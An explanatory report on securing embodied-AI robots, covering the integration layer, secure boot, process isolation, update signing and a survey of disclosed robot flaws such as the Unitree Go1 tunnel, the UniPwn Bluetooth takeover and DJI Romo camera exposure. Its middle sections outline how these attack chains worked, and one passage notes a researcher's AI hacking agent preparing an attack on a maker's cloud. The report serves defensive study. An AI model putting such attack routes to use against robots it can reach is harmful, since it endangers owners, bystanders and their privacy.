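# Secure integration layers for embodied AI: operating systems, edge control, software updates and allied certification

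## What the integration layer is and where it sits in a robot

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving car. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) describes the name as partly marketing, meant to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. But the name also marks a real difference. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the term only for systems that learned how to perceive, reason and act, and that keep adjusting to changes in their surroundings. By that definition, a factory arm that repeats a fixed program is a robot but not embodied AI.

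The integration layer is the software that connects a robot's sensors and actuators to the AI models, applications and services that use them. An actuator turns a command into movement, and is usually a motor with its gearing and drive electronics. The layer is needed because an AI model produces words or lists of numbers, a motor needs a steady stream of electrical commands, and the people who run the robot send requests over a network. Anyone who controls the integration layer can control the robot's movements, and researchers have found serious security holes in this layer on robots already on sale.

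### One instruction, from the cloud to the joint

In an invented example, a hospital in Japan uses a humanoid robot to fetch supplies from its storeroom. A Chinese company made the motors and an American company made the AI model. A German company, the integrator, assembled the parts, wrote the software that connects them and sold the robot to the hospital. A nurse types "bring the box" on a tablet.

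The request goes to a cloud service, a program in a distant data centre, which checks that the nurse is allowed to give orders and picks a robot. A planning model then breaks the task into steps. In Google DeepMind's (2025) design, the planning model sends each step to a second model in ordinary language, such as "walk to the left-hand shelf". The successor that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July can plan tasks that last several minutes.

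The second model is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for a version small enough to run on the robot itself lists the inputs as text, images and the robot's readings of its own body, and the output as "Robot actions as numerical values." A filter that screens text for dangerous wording cannot check these numbers. It can also miss danger in the text instructions that come earlier. As Feng and colleagues point out, an order with no harmful word in it can still lead to a dangerous movement, because a check on language does not test whether the action suits the room or the machine.

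A controller then turns the intended movement into commands for individual joints while keeping the robot upright. Lower levels of control run faster. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* describes three levels in the Helix 02 system, made by the American company Figure. The top level interprets language and puts behaviours in order, the middle one produces whole-body movements 200 times a second, and the bottom one executes them 1,000 times a second. The bottom level replaced more than 109,000 lines of code. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, it is a neural network with 10 million parameters that takes in the state of every joint and the motion of the body and outputs a command for each actuator. Engineers can therefore no longer check the part that keeps this robot upright by reading it line by line.

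Other teams divide the body differently. *System Implementation*, from a Carnegie Mellon University student project on the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, describes a learned controller for the legs and a separate method for the arms. The leg controller turns joint positions and speeds into torque (twisting force).

Before a command is sent to the motors, another component can check it against limits on speed, force or position, then pass, change or block it. The industry has many names for this component; this report calls it a "command gate". Commands that get through the gate travel to the motor drive along a bus, a set of wires that many joints share. The drive sets the current in the motor, and the motor turns the joint.

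Data travels back up the same path, and most of it does not go far. Sensors in the joint measure its angle and speed, and the controller needs those readings within about a millisecond to correct its next command. Camera images go up to the vision-language-action model. The planning model needs only enough data to judge whether the step succeeded, such as whether the box is in the robot's hands. The cloud service may get only a report that the task is done and any logs the maker collects.

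Two parts of the integration layer work underneath this path, so they do not appear on it. The embodied operating system starts the robot's computers, separates its programs and controls their access to hardware. Middleware carries messages between the programs. The best-known example is ROS 2, which is free and open source.

| Part of the hospital robot | Who supplies it | In the integration layer? |
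|---|---|---|
| Cloud service and the nurse's app | German integrator | No, they use the layer |
| Planning model and vision-language-action model | American AI company | No, they use the layer |
| Embodied operating system, middleware, hardware drivers, update software | German integrator | Yes |
| Controller | German integrator | Yes |
| Command gate | German integrator | Yes |
| Motor drives and joints | Chinese motor maker | No, the layer ends at the bus |

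The controller's place in the table is debatable. In Figure's robot it is itself an AI model, so it could reasonably go with the other models above the layer. This report puts it inside the layer because it has to match one particular body and the robot falls over without it. Feng and colleagues divide the robot differently, into four levels: physical parts; system software and middleware; algorithms; and cloud services with their data. The integration layer spans three of these levels, since they put the controller with the algorithms and the delivery of updates with the cloud. They present their scheme as one useful decomposition among several, which seems the right way to treat any such scheme.

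### Two names without an agreed definition

"Integration layer" and "embodied operating system" are descriptive terms, and no standards body appears to have published an agreed definition of either. The closest work is at IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards. Its planned *Standard for System Architecture for Embodied Intelligence Operating Systems in Industry* is to cover modules, interfaces and system security, but IEEE authorised the work only in February 2026, and the group behind it had published no standards as of April. China also released a national framework for humanoid standards in February. The framework reserves a place for system software, according to Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026), but it is a plan for standards still to come.

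Companies and researchers use the term "operating system" for different things. Menlo's *Asimov OS* is close to the hardware. It covers motor control, sensor readings and hard safety limits, and translates AI agents' instructions into movement. The Californian company OpenMind compares its OM1 to Android because it is open and runs on many manufacturers' machines, according to OODA Loop's *OpenMind wants to be the Android operating system of humanoid robots*. The Robot Report lists American models and China's DeepSeek among the AI models that work with OM1, and China's Unitree robots among the machines it runs on, so a single installation can combine suppliers from rival states. LimX Dynamics uses the term for software that connects reasoning to whole-body motion control, as Geeky Gadgets describes it. *The Embodied Operating System* (Kabtoul, 2026) uses it for a runtime on which developers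 program complete robot applications.

Research papers use the word more broadly. *ABot-AgentOS* places its system above the low-level controllers, where it handles planning, memory and result checking. *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026) uses the word in roughly the same sense, for a system that calls up skills, verifies that they worked, and reuses the experience. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) is more interesting for security because it separates the AI's planning from physical execution and passes everything between them through files. This leaves a record that programs can add to but not delete from, and a set of safety checks constrains what the robot then does.

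In ordinary computing, an operating system starts the machine, shares out its hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Some embodied operating systems do part of that job, and others run on top of software that does it. A buyer who reads that a robot has a "secure embodied operating system" therefore cannot tell from that phrase whether anyone has secured the start-up, the motor commands or only the task planner. This loose use of the term also causes practical problems. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) found no shared baseline for making robots work together. It also found that middleware interfaces differ between vendors and sites, so engineers redo the integration for each deployment. One of its examples is hospitals, where robots from several makers have to share corridors and lifts.

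### Safety, security and keys

Safety traditionally concerns accidents, such as those caused by a worn part or a misread sensor, while security concerns people who mean to do harm. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. In robots the two easily overlap. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an attacker feeds false signals to a robot's laser scanner, which is a security incident. If the robot then hits someone, it is a safety incident too. A safety function, such as an emergency stop, is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury.

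Most protections for robot software rely on a few ideas from cryptography. One is the *hash*, a short, fixed-length number computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and for the hash functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A *digital signature* links a file to whoever approved it. The signer has a matching pair of very long numbers called keys: a secret *private key* and a *public key* that anyone may have. To sign an update, the company computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. When the update arrives, the robot computes the hash itself and uses the public key, which it already holds, to check the signature against it. The check succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and not a single bit of the file has changed since it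 was signed. This establishes who approved the software but doesn't assess its quality, so a faulty or malicious update with a valid signature will also pass. The private key used to sign updates is called the *signing key*, and whoever holds it decides what the robot will run.

*Firmware* is software stored inside a device to run that device. Each motor drive usually has its own firmware, so a humanoid contains dozens of small computers besides the main one, and the software on all of them needs maintenance.

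A *real-time deadline* is the moment after which a correct answer is no longer useful. A controller that issues 1,000 commands a second has one millisecond for each. A round trip to a distant data centre commonly takes tens of milliseconds, and by then a stumbling robot's position has changed. Balance therefore needs edge control, which is computed on the robot or at its site.

### Where the parts come from

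Chinese companies build most of the world's humanoids, though research firms disagree about how large the majority is. IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 77.9% of them from China, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). A rival count, in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), came to about 19,100. Both counts imply around 19,000 Chinese robots, but IDC's includes roughly 5,500 from elsewhere and the other fewer than 600, perhaps because the firms define a humanoid differently. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a total between the two, just over 22,000, with 86% from five Chinese companies. Counterpoint also found that more than 60% went into entertainment,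 research and the production of training data, and only 5% into warehousing and logistics.

The supply of parts is less one-sided. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a 2026 study from a Berlin institute that follows China, puts China's share of the key companies in the humanoid component supply chain at 63%, including makers of many kinds of actuator. But most of the major Chinese robot makers use chips or software from the American company Nvidia and still look to American research for advances in vision-language-action models. Three companies, one German and two Japanese, supply 90% of the special screws that robots need for precise positioning.

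In June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a real robot similar to the invented one, a reference humanoid for researchers. It has a body from Unitree, hands from Sharpa, and NVIDIA's computer, software and AI models. eWeek's *Nvidia, Unitree, and Sharpa Launch New Humanoid Robot for Physical AI Research* notes that Unitree is Chinese and Sharpa is based in Singapore. ETH Zurich is to be one of the first users, which adds Switzerland to China, Singapore and the United States.

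Governments are particularly concerned about who controls software updates. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving an adversary, and that the danger grows if Chinese firms become the main suppliers. This is a scenario about future AI, not something a manufacturer has done, and the paper argues that existing good practice, properly applied, could reduce the risk. In July 2026, the United States announced a ban on new foreign-made humanoids (ABC News, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026). According to an estimate in the same article, Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, so a country that refuses Chinese hardware currently has few alternatives.

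Another response is allied certification, in which allied countries would agree on common requirements for the robot and accept one another's test results. The Japanese hospital has an interest in this because the people who could explain the AI model are in the United States and those who wrote the integration layer are in Germany.

### Who can command it, update it and stop it

The nurse can command the robot through the hospital's account, and so can anyone at the German integrator who has remote access for maintenance. If the AI model runs in the American company's data centre, that company's servers send the controller every step for carrying out the nurse's request, and an intruder on those servers could send steps too. At the lowest level, many motor drives carry out any well-formed command that arrives on their bus, whichever program sent it.

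Updates involve more than one signing key. The integrator signs the integration layer, while the firmware in the drives may accept only files that the Chinese motor maker has signed. A model in a data centre needs no signature, so the American company can replace it overnight and change how the robot behaves without installing anything on it. The hospital may hold no key, and at best it chooses when to install the updates that the others send.

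A robot's emergency stop button may act on one part of the machine, on all of it or on a whole zone of the building. Singapore's workplace safety council, in advice that ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore reprint, recommends a notice at each button that explains which. A humanoid falls if the power to its legs is cut, and the body in Nvidia's reference design weighs 68 kilograms. A gentler stop, in which the robot first puts down its load and crouches, needs a working controller, so it depends on the software that may have gone wrong. The integrator could also halt every robot it has sold with a single signed update, and so could a thief who had copied its signing key.

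## How robots have been compromised and what the layer must guarantee

Most public evidence about compromised robots comes from researchers who broke into machines they had bought. Attacks by strangers are rarer. In the clearest example in *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), an overview by the security company Recorded Future, a remote hacker broadcast obscenities and racial slurs through Ecovacs robot vacuums. The other cases mainly show what an attacker could have done, so it is important to distinguish the number of robots the researchers controlled from the number they only counted.

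### A hidden tunnel in the Go1

Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre examined their own Unitree Go1 robot dogs and found a program that starts when the robot does and opens a tunnel, a connection that lets someone far away reach the robot as if they were on the same local network. The program belongs to CloudSail, a commercial service for managing equipment remotely. Unitree did not mention it in the robot's documentation or ask owners to opt in, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the official disclosure by AHA!, a group of hackers in Austin, Texas.

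Anyone with a valid access key could use the tunnel, and the researchers recovered one. With it they could list every connected device and open tunnels to them, CyberInsider reported. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that they tested the flaw only on each other's robots, but also found that robot dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point. The robot also had a widely known default password that gave full control. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* explains that changing the password helped little because some of the robot's own programs relied on it.

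The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-2894 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where severity scores run from 0 to 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, gives it 6.6, which is medium, although Axios called it critical, a label that starts at 9.0. AHA! tentatively gave 6.1, but the ratings it listed come to 6.6 in the standard formula. The ratings for damage are at their maximum, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) lists the technical impact as "total". The score is only medium because the raters assumed that an attacker must first obtain a privileged key. Without that assumption, the same formula gives 8.1, which is high. The assumption looks generous to Unitree, because Axios also reported that anyone who came across a public web interface could watch the cameras of connected robots without logging in.

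The researchers had told Unitree of their suspicions in a Twitter post in December 2023. The company revoked the key within days after they published their findings in March 2025. AHA! still advised owners to disable the service, since Unitree could issue a new key at any time. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the key, that it had shut the service down and that its newer models were unaffected. It also described such services as a "common feature among many robots on the market."

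### From one robot to the next

In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published a second set of flaws, which they named UniPwn, affecting Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), there was no known earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The weak point was the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi. Unitree had built fixed encryption keys into the software, and Makris had already made them public. The setup program also acted on input without checking it, and it ran with root privileges, which gave it full control of the computer.

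The published demonstration only rebooted a robot, but the researchers said the flaw would also let an infected robot find others within Bluetooth range and infect them without anyone's help. BeyondMachines lists four catalogue entries for UniPwn, with severity scores of 8.2, 7.3, 5.0 and 4.7. None is critical on its own, but the takeover combined several weaknesses.

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. Makris was particularly worried about a police force in Nottinghamshire, England, which was testing a Go2 and had not responded to the researchers' attempts to warn it.

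Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, tested the spread between robots on only two G1 EDUs in one room and published the results in August 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), an attacker now needed a key for the specific robot, but Unitree's cloud service would give that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Another flaw, in the Wi-Fi setup, then gave root access to the computer that controls the robot's walking. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the Bluetooth attack a high score of 7.7.

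Unitree handled this report better. It added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published. On 1 September it released firmware that reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, though Laflamme has not checked this himself. He praised the company's quick response and received $6,700 in rewards, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). New flaws keep appearing, however. A Go2 flaw disclosed in October has a critical severity score of 9.4, though OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists no known exploitation.

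### What the G1 sends to its maker

People other than intruders might also watch through a robot's sensors. In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches took a G1 apart, copied its file system and monitored its network traffic (*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, 2025). He works for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells security software for robots. His shorter paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), describes a ten-minute capture of telemetry, the status data that the robot sends to outside servers. The robot sent this data every five minutes without notifying its operator. The captured reports covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and which services were switched on.

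It is unclear whether the robot also sent sound and pictures. Mayoral-Vilches found a program that continuously captures audio and software that can stream video to a cloud service, and he argued that these could be used for surveillance. But he wrote that his limited inspection "didn't allow us to confirm this". The summary of his longer report nevertheless lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits, and Recorded Future repeats the claim as a finding in a caption. He also recorded about one megabit per second going to the main server, which would be nearly 40 megabytes over five minutes. That is far more than a list of joint temperatures needs and enough for low-quality video, but it could also be a brief peak.

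He found that Unitree had encrypted the configuration files on several G1s with the same key, so a key copied from one robot decrypts that layer on the others. He only partly broke a second layer of scrambling. He also ran an AI hacking agent on the robot itself, and it prepared an attack on Unitree's cloud. The servers rejected anonymous logins, and he chose not to try logging in with the robot's own credentials, so it is not known whether that would have worked.

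Despite all this, Mayoral-Vilches judged the G1's security the most mature he had seen in a commercial robot. He told Unitree about the findings before publishing. The company's statement that month mentioned "network-related issues", which may or may not refer to the telemetry.

### One login for thousands of robots

The same mistake, a credential that works on more robots than it should, appears in much cheaper machines. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a later paper in the same series, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used a human-supervised AI agent to examine three consumer robots. They reported 38 flaws: 9 in a Hookii lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell exoskeleton worn to help with walking, and 17 in a HOBOT window cleaner.

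Every Hookii mower used the same credentials to reach the company's message server, and the server still had its default administrator password. The researchers saw 267 mowers connected and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them, but this does not prove that they could move a stranger's mower. They ran 16 kinds of command on the window cleaner, including motor commands, without logging in. They inferred that someone up to about 70 metres away could switch off the suction while the robot was attached to a window. The exoskeleton also accepted Bluetooth commands from anyone in range, including commands to its motors. The team never confirmed a suspected bug that might invert a motor setting, and it found two of the exoskeleton's 12 flaws only by reading code.

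The team tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". The researchers rated the severity of the flaws themselves and did not apply for catalogue numbers. By their own figures, the AI agent took about 7 hours, against an estimated 33 for experts, a smaller gap than their conclusion that AI now finds in hours what once took months. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about 5 hours, with similar results.

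In February 2026, The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* revealed that cameras inside people's homes had been exposed. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller, and he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. His program presented the token (a digital pass) for his own vacuum, and the servers accepted it for about 7,000 others, in 24 countries according to Fortune (2026). He could steer these vacuums, watch and listen through their live feeds and see floor plans as the vacuums mapped them. He told The Verge that he had tested the camera access with a friend.

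DroneXL (2026) had praised the Romo at its European launch for storing maps on the device instead of in the cloud, but later pointed out that local map storage did not protect a live camera feed. DJI said in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had found the flaw itself in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* described the problem as not fully fixed when the story broke. DJI later said that it had fully resolved the problem and had found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. It also listed three security certifications that the Romo already held.

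Vacuums from the American company SharkNinja had a similar gap. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher who uses the name tokay0 bought two and found that the digital certificate from one could be used to command the other. On models with the right hardware, this gave access to the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. While monitoring a single cloud region for one day, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 of which gave a reply associated with the command feature. Neither figure is a count of robots that were taken over. *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (Mirchandani, 2026) described the flaw as unpatched on 20 July, the same day tokay0 recorded a fix. SharkNinja made the repair in its cloud, so owners did not have to install anything.

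### Backdoor or carelessness

Someone chose to install CloudSail on the Go1 and set it to start automatically, but it is unclear whether they meant to create a backdoor, a hidden way into the robot, or did so through careless engineering. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called it an intentional breach of national security. Makris told Axios that he could not tell whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or had simply been sloppy.

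The default password and open web interface suggest carelessness, since a spy would presumably want to keep others out. But the service was also undocumented and kept running for more than a year after the first warning, which could indicate intent. Software analysis cannot establish the motive. Logs of who used the tunnel or internal company messages might, but the published disclosures include neither. The motive for the G1's telemetry is also unclear. The maker could want joint temperatures for maintenance and still be wrong not to tell the owner.

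The other flaws look like ordinary mistakes, and companies outside China make them too. Spain's cybersecurity agency has published three high-severity flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog made by the American company Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without a login. The agency knew of no fix, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

The right remedy depends on the maker's intent. Independent testing and prompt updates help if the maker is careless, but a hostile maker can compromise robots through its own validly signed updates.

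### Counting attacks and defences

A handful of cases is a poor guide to how common each kind of flaw is. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) tried to organise the research on humanoids. They started with 530 papers, read 150 in full and kept 89. From these they drew 39 attacks and 35 defences, which they sorted into seven layers: the physical body, sensing and perception, data processing, middleware, decision-making, applications, and social interaction with people. They found many attacks on AI models but few matching defences. About a third of the papers dealt with middleware, and few papers followed an attack from one layer into another.

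Surve and colleagues also built a scoring method that weights attacks by risk and compares them with a robot's defences. Three robots, Pepper, Digit and the G1 EDU, scored between 39.9% and 79.5%. These percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers acknowledge that no major public attack on a humanoid had happened by then, so they could not test the scores against real incidents. Their random simulations can show that a score is stable, but not that a higher-scoring robot is harder to break into.

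Mayoral-Vilches objects that it is too early to systematize a field with so little evidence, and that hands-on work finds mistakes no model would predict. The 2026 cases support him on at least one point, because the seven layers include no separate layer for the maker's cloud service, where the ownership check was missing for the G1 EDU and where DJI and SharkNinja had to make repairs.

A newer count uses disclosed flaws instead of research papers. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database. It has 255 records specific to robots, and 167 of them describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group could confirm that a fix existed for only 127 of the 255, or about half, whereas the share for AI software was 90%. In its judgment, 81 of the robot flaws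 could have serious consequences for physical safety, though it stresses that these are not proven attacks. Databases like this also depend on which robots researchers can obtain. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree attracts so much attention partly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. A maker may therefore have few entries only because its robots are expensive.

### Eight properties

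The cases suggest eight properties that an integration layer should guarantee.

1. Only authorized commands. The layer accepts a command only from a person or program with permission to give that command to that robot. Azdoufal's token was genuine, but DJI's servers did not limit it to his own vacuum.
2. Only approved software. The robot installs and runs only software that carries a valid signature from an approved party. The window cleaner accepted firmware data without any signature. Hypershell protected its updates with a checksum, which catches accidental damage but which an attacker can simply recalculate.
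3. Isolation of faults. A flaw in one program does not give control of the others, and a secret copied from one robot does not open the rest. On the G1 EDU, a flaw in Wi-Fi setup led to the computer that moves the legs.
4. Bounded movement. Speed, force and position stay within safe limits, whoever sent the command. This protects the wearer of an exoskeleton when the check on authorization has already failed.
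5. Response in time. Commands, security checks and stops all finish before their deadlines. The cases offer the least support for this property, since none of them turned on a delay. It follows instead from the real-time deadlines of balance control, which a slow security check could miss.
6. Control over data leaving the robot. The owner can see and limit what the robot sends, through every channel. The Hookii mower has its own mobile-network modem, which no documented setting turns off, so blocking it on the home Wi-Fi would not be enough.
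7. Verifiable state. The owner can establish which software the robot is running. Go1 owners could not learn about the tunnel from the documentation, and Makris warned that malware in a robot's start-up routine could secretly disable later firmware updates.
8. Safe stopping and recovery. People can bring the robot to a safe condition in an emergency, and can afterwards restore software that they trust. On the Vision 60, an attacker on the local network could cut off the real operator and keep them from taking back control.

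### Where the properties conflict

Restricting commands to authorized people can make it harder to stop a robot in an emergency. The Vision 60 needs stricter access, because anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could send commands, including the emergency stop. Giving one logged-in operator exclusive control would address this, but if that operator collapses or their tablet breaks, a colleague would be unable to stop the robot. Designers can reduce the problem by requiring less authorization to stop a robot than to start it, for example with a physical stop button that anyone can use and a login to set the robot moving again. This only works if stopping is safe. A humanoid can fall if its legs lose power, and a window-cleaning robot can fall if it cuts its suction.

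Allowing a robot to run only approved software can take control away from its owner. Unitree installed the Go1's tunnel, so the tunnel would have counted as approved. AHA!'s instructions for disabling it required logging in with the default password, itself a security weakness. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum. On a fully locked robot, owners would have had to wait for Unitree to disable the tunnel. The effect on owners therefore depends largely on who approves the software and whether owners can at least switch a component off.

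Privacy and verification also conflict. The G1 sends its maker a list of running services, which could reveal that a robot is infected. An owner who blocks all outgoing data gains privacy but may lose that warning. It would be better to let the owner choose what the robot reports and to whom. A hospital could then have the list of services sent to its own security staff and keep the camera images inside the building.

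Isolation can delay repairs. For Unitree's robots, Mayoral-Vilches recommends using a separate Wi-Fi network and switching Bluetooth off, which would have blocked the wireless attacks. If the owner also disconnects the robot from the internet, it no longer receives updates automatically, and nobody can stop it from outside the building. Unitree and SharkNinja could each fix a serious vulnerability for all their customers at once because the robots depended on a central service. That dependence had also let one faulty permission check expose robots across a whole fleet.

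## The operating system: secure start-up, isolation and access to hardware

The embodied operating system is responsible for two of the eight properties: the robot starts only approved software, and a flaw in one program does not give an attacker control of the others. Application programs cannot ensure either property themselves, because an attacker who controls a program also controls any checks inside it.

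### From read-only code to the application

In secure boot, each stage of start-up checks the next stage's signature before running it. No earlier stage can check the first one, so it must be impossible to alter. In most robot computers, this root of trust consists of the boot ROM, a small program the chip's maker builds permanently into the silicon, and a row of fuses, which are bits that can change only once. Before the hospital robot from the first section leaves the factory, the German integrator burns the hash of its public key into those fuses. The robot then starts up as follows.

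1. The boot ROM reads the integrator's public key and the bootloader, a program that prepares the machine, from ordinary storage. It hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the bootloader's signature.
2. The bootloader sets up the main memory. It then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the hardware. It also checks the file that lists the computer's devices and their addresses.
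3. The kernel checks the file system, which is too large to hash at every start. Designers therefore split it into blocks and arrange the hashes in a tree. The kernel checks the signature on the top hash once, then checks each block when it reads it.
4. The middleware, the controller and the applications load from the checked file system. Anything that changes after delivery, such as settings, maps and downloaded AI models, usually sits outside it and needs its own check.

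Some products end the chain after the second step. An intruder who gains root access once can then alter a program on disk, and the altered program will run every time the robot starts. Makris warns of this kind of malware, hidden in a Unitree robot's start-up routine. If the chain extends to the applications, the robot will not load the altered program.

Secure boot checks program files when they load but does not monitor what the programs do afterwards. The UniPwn flaws were in Unitree's own setup program, which would have passed even the strictest secure boot. A restart would remove an intruder who had exploited them, but the intruder could get back in the same way.

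The damage from a stolen signing key depends on which stage it signs. If a thief copies the key for applications, the integrator can issue a new kernel that no longer accepts it. The key whose hash is in the chip's fuses is much harder to replace. Every robot with that hash will accept the thief's bootloader, which can then skip all later checks. Some chips have room for several hashes and a way to cancel each one, so the integrator can switch to a spare key. Otherwise the only full remedy is to replace the chip. The thief still has to get the malicious software onto the robot, through physical access, a break-in at the update server or another flaw.

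The main computer's secure boot also does not cover the firmware in the motor drives. If a drive accepts unsigned firmware over the bus, a program that gains access to the bus once can replace that firmware. The replacement would survive a restart and even a complete reinstallation of the main computer's software. It could ignore speed limits or report false joint angles, and a command gate further up would keep checking commands that the drive no longer followed. Each drive therefore needs its own signature check. A separate circuit that can cut the motors' power is also useful because it works regardless of the drive's firmware.

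### Separating the programs

Approved programs still have flaws, so the operating system has to limit what each one can reach. It usually does this by running each program as a *process*. The kernel gives the process its own map of memory, and the processor blocks access to any address outside that map. This works as long as the kernel is sound, but mainstream kernels are too big for anyone to be sure of that. Heiser (2026) concludes in *seL4* that systems with tens of millions of lines of code contain thousands of faults, based on a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. The public vulnerability list includes about ten critical Linux exploits a year.

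A *virtual machine* puts the barrier below the operating system. A program called a hypervisor gives a complete operating system its own share of the computer, so an attacker who takes over the Linux inside controls only that share. A *separation kernel* fixes these shares, called partitions, in advance. Each partition keeps the same processor cores, memory and devices until the next restart. This makes the system predictable, but a busy partition cannot use another partition's idle core.

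A *capability* is permission to use one resource in a stated way, such as reading one block of memory or sending on one channel. The kernel keeps the list of capabilities, so a program cannot forge one. A program can pass on a weaker copy of a capability it holds and withdraw it later.

Capabilities also prevent the confused deputy attack. Suppose a diagnostic service is allowed to write to the motor bus, and any program may ask it to save a report at a named location. If a hijacked program names the bus as the location, a system that checks permissions by user account will allow the write because the service is permitted to make it. In a capability system, the hijacked program would have to pass the service its own permission to write to the bus, which it doesn't have.

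### Keeping a hijacked AI program off the motor bus

Suppose an attacker takes over the program that runs the hospital robot's vision-language-action model. On an ordinary Linux robot, that program shares a kernel with the software that drives the motor bus. If the program runs with root privileges, or its user account has access to the bus, the attacker can send motor commands that bypass both the controller and the command gate.

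Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Jiao*, describe a design that closes this route. It uses Jailhouse, an existing hypervisor, as a separation kernel. Linux, ROS 2 and the AI programs share one partition, and real-time control runs in another. The processor accesses the bus hardware through a range of memory addresses, and only the control partition's memory map includes that range. Even an attacker who fully controls the Linux kernel therefore has no address to write a motor command to.

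Linux can only write messages, such as a request to change a setting, to a block of shared memory. The control partition checks each message for corruption, order and age, then checks the requested value and applies or rejects it. A third partition controls the lines that enable the motors and engage the brakes. It checks for a regular signal from the controller and compares commands with fixed limits. If it detects a fault, it can stop the motors regardless of what is on the bus, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the robot can move again.

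The corruption check is a checksum, which catches accidental errors, but an attacker can calculate a correct checksum for a harmful message. The memory map and the limits on values protect against deliberate misuse. Isolation doesn't stop the AI program from requesting a dangerous movement through the channel it is allowed to use, so the command gate has to block those requests.

### Direct memory access and shared caches

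Cameras, network chips and graphics processors read and write memory directly, because passing every image through the main processor would be slow. The memory maps that restrict programs do not restrict these devices, so a hijacked camera driver could make the camera chip write its next picture over the controller's memory. The usual protection is an IOMMU, hardware that gives each device its own memory map. Without one, the designer has to trust both the devices and their drivers, according to a reply on the seL4 mailing list. Simple machines can leave such devices out, but a robot that uses cameras and runs AI models needs them.

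Processor cores often share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A busy vision program can push the controller's data out of the cache, so that the controller has to wait for slower memory. A hostile program can also time its own memory accesses to work out what another program has been doing, which may reveal a secret such as a cryptographic key. Ordinary memory protection does not prevent this. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work on a remedy called time protection, whose verification was still under way in June.

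Yen and colleagues measured the delays on an industrial arm whose controller runs once a millisecond. When vision software ran on the same system, cycle length was off by up to 321.5 microseconds. Partitions reduced the largest error to 32.8 microseconds and the typical spread by 84.5%. The controller did not miss a cycle in either ten-minute recording, so the experiment shows that partitions made the timing steadier, but not that they prevented a failure. PREEMPT_RT, an option that makes Linux respond faster, changes when programs run but adds no new barrier between their memories.

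### What the seL4 proofs establish

All these barriers depend on the kernel or hypervisor that enforces them. seL4 is the best-known attempt to prove such a program correct. It is a *microkernel*, a kernel cut down to the few functions that need full control of the hardware, and has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs.

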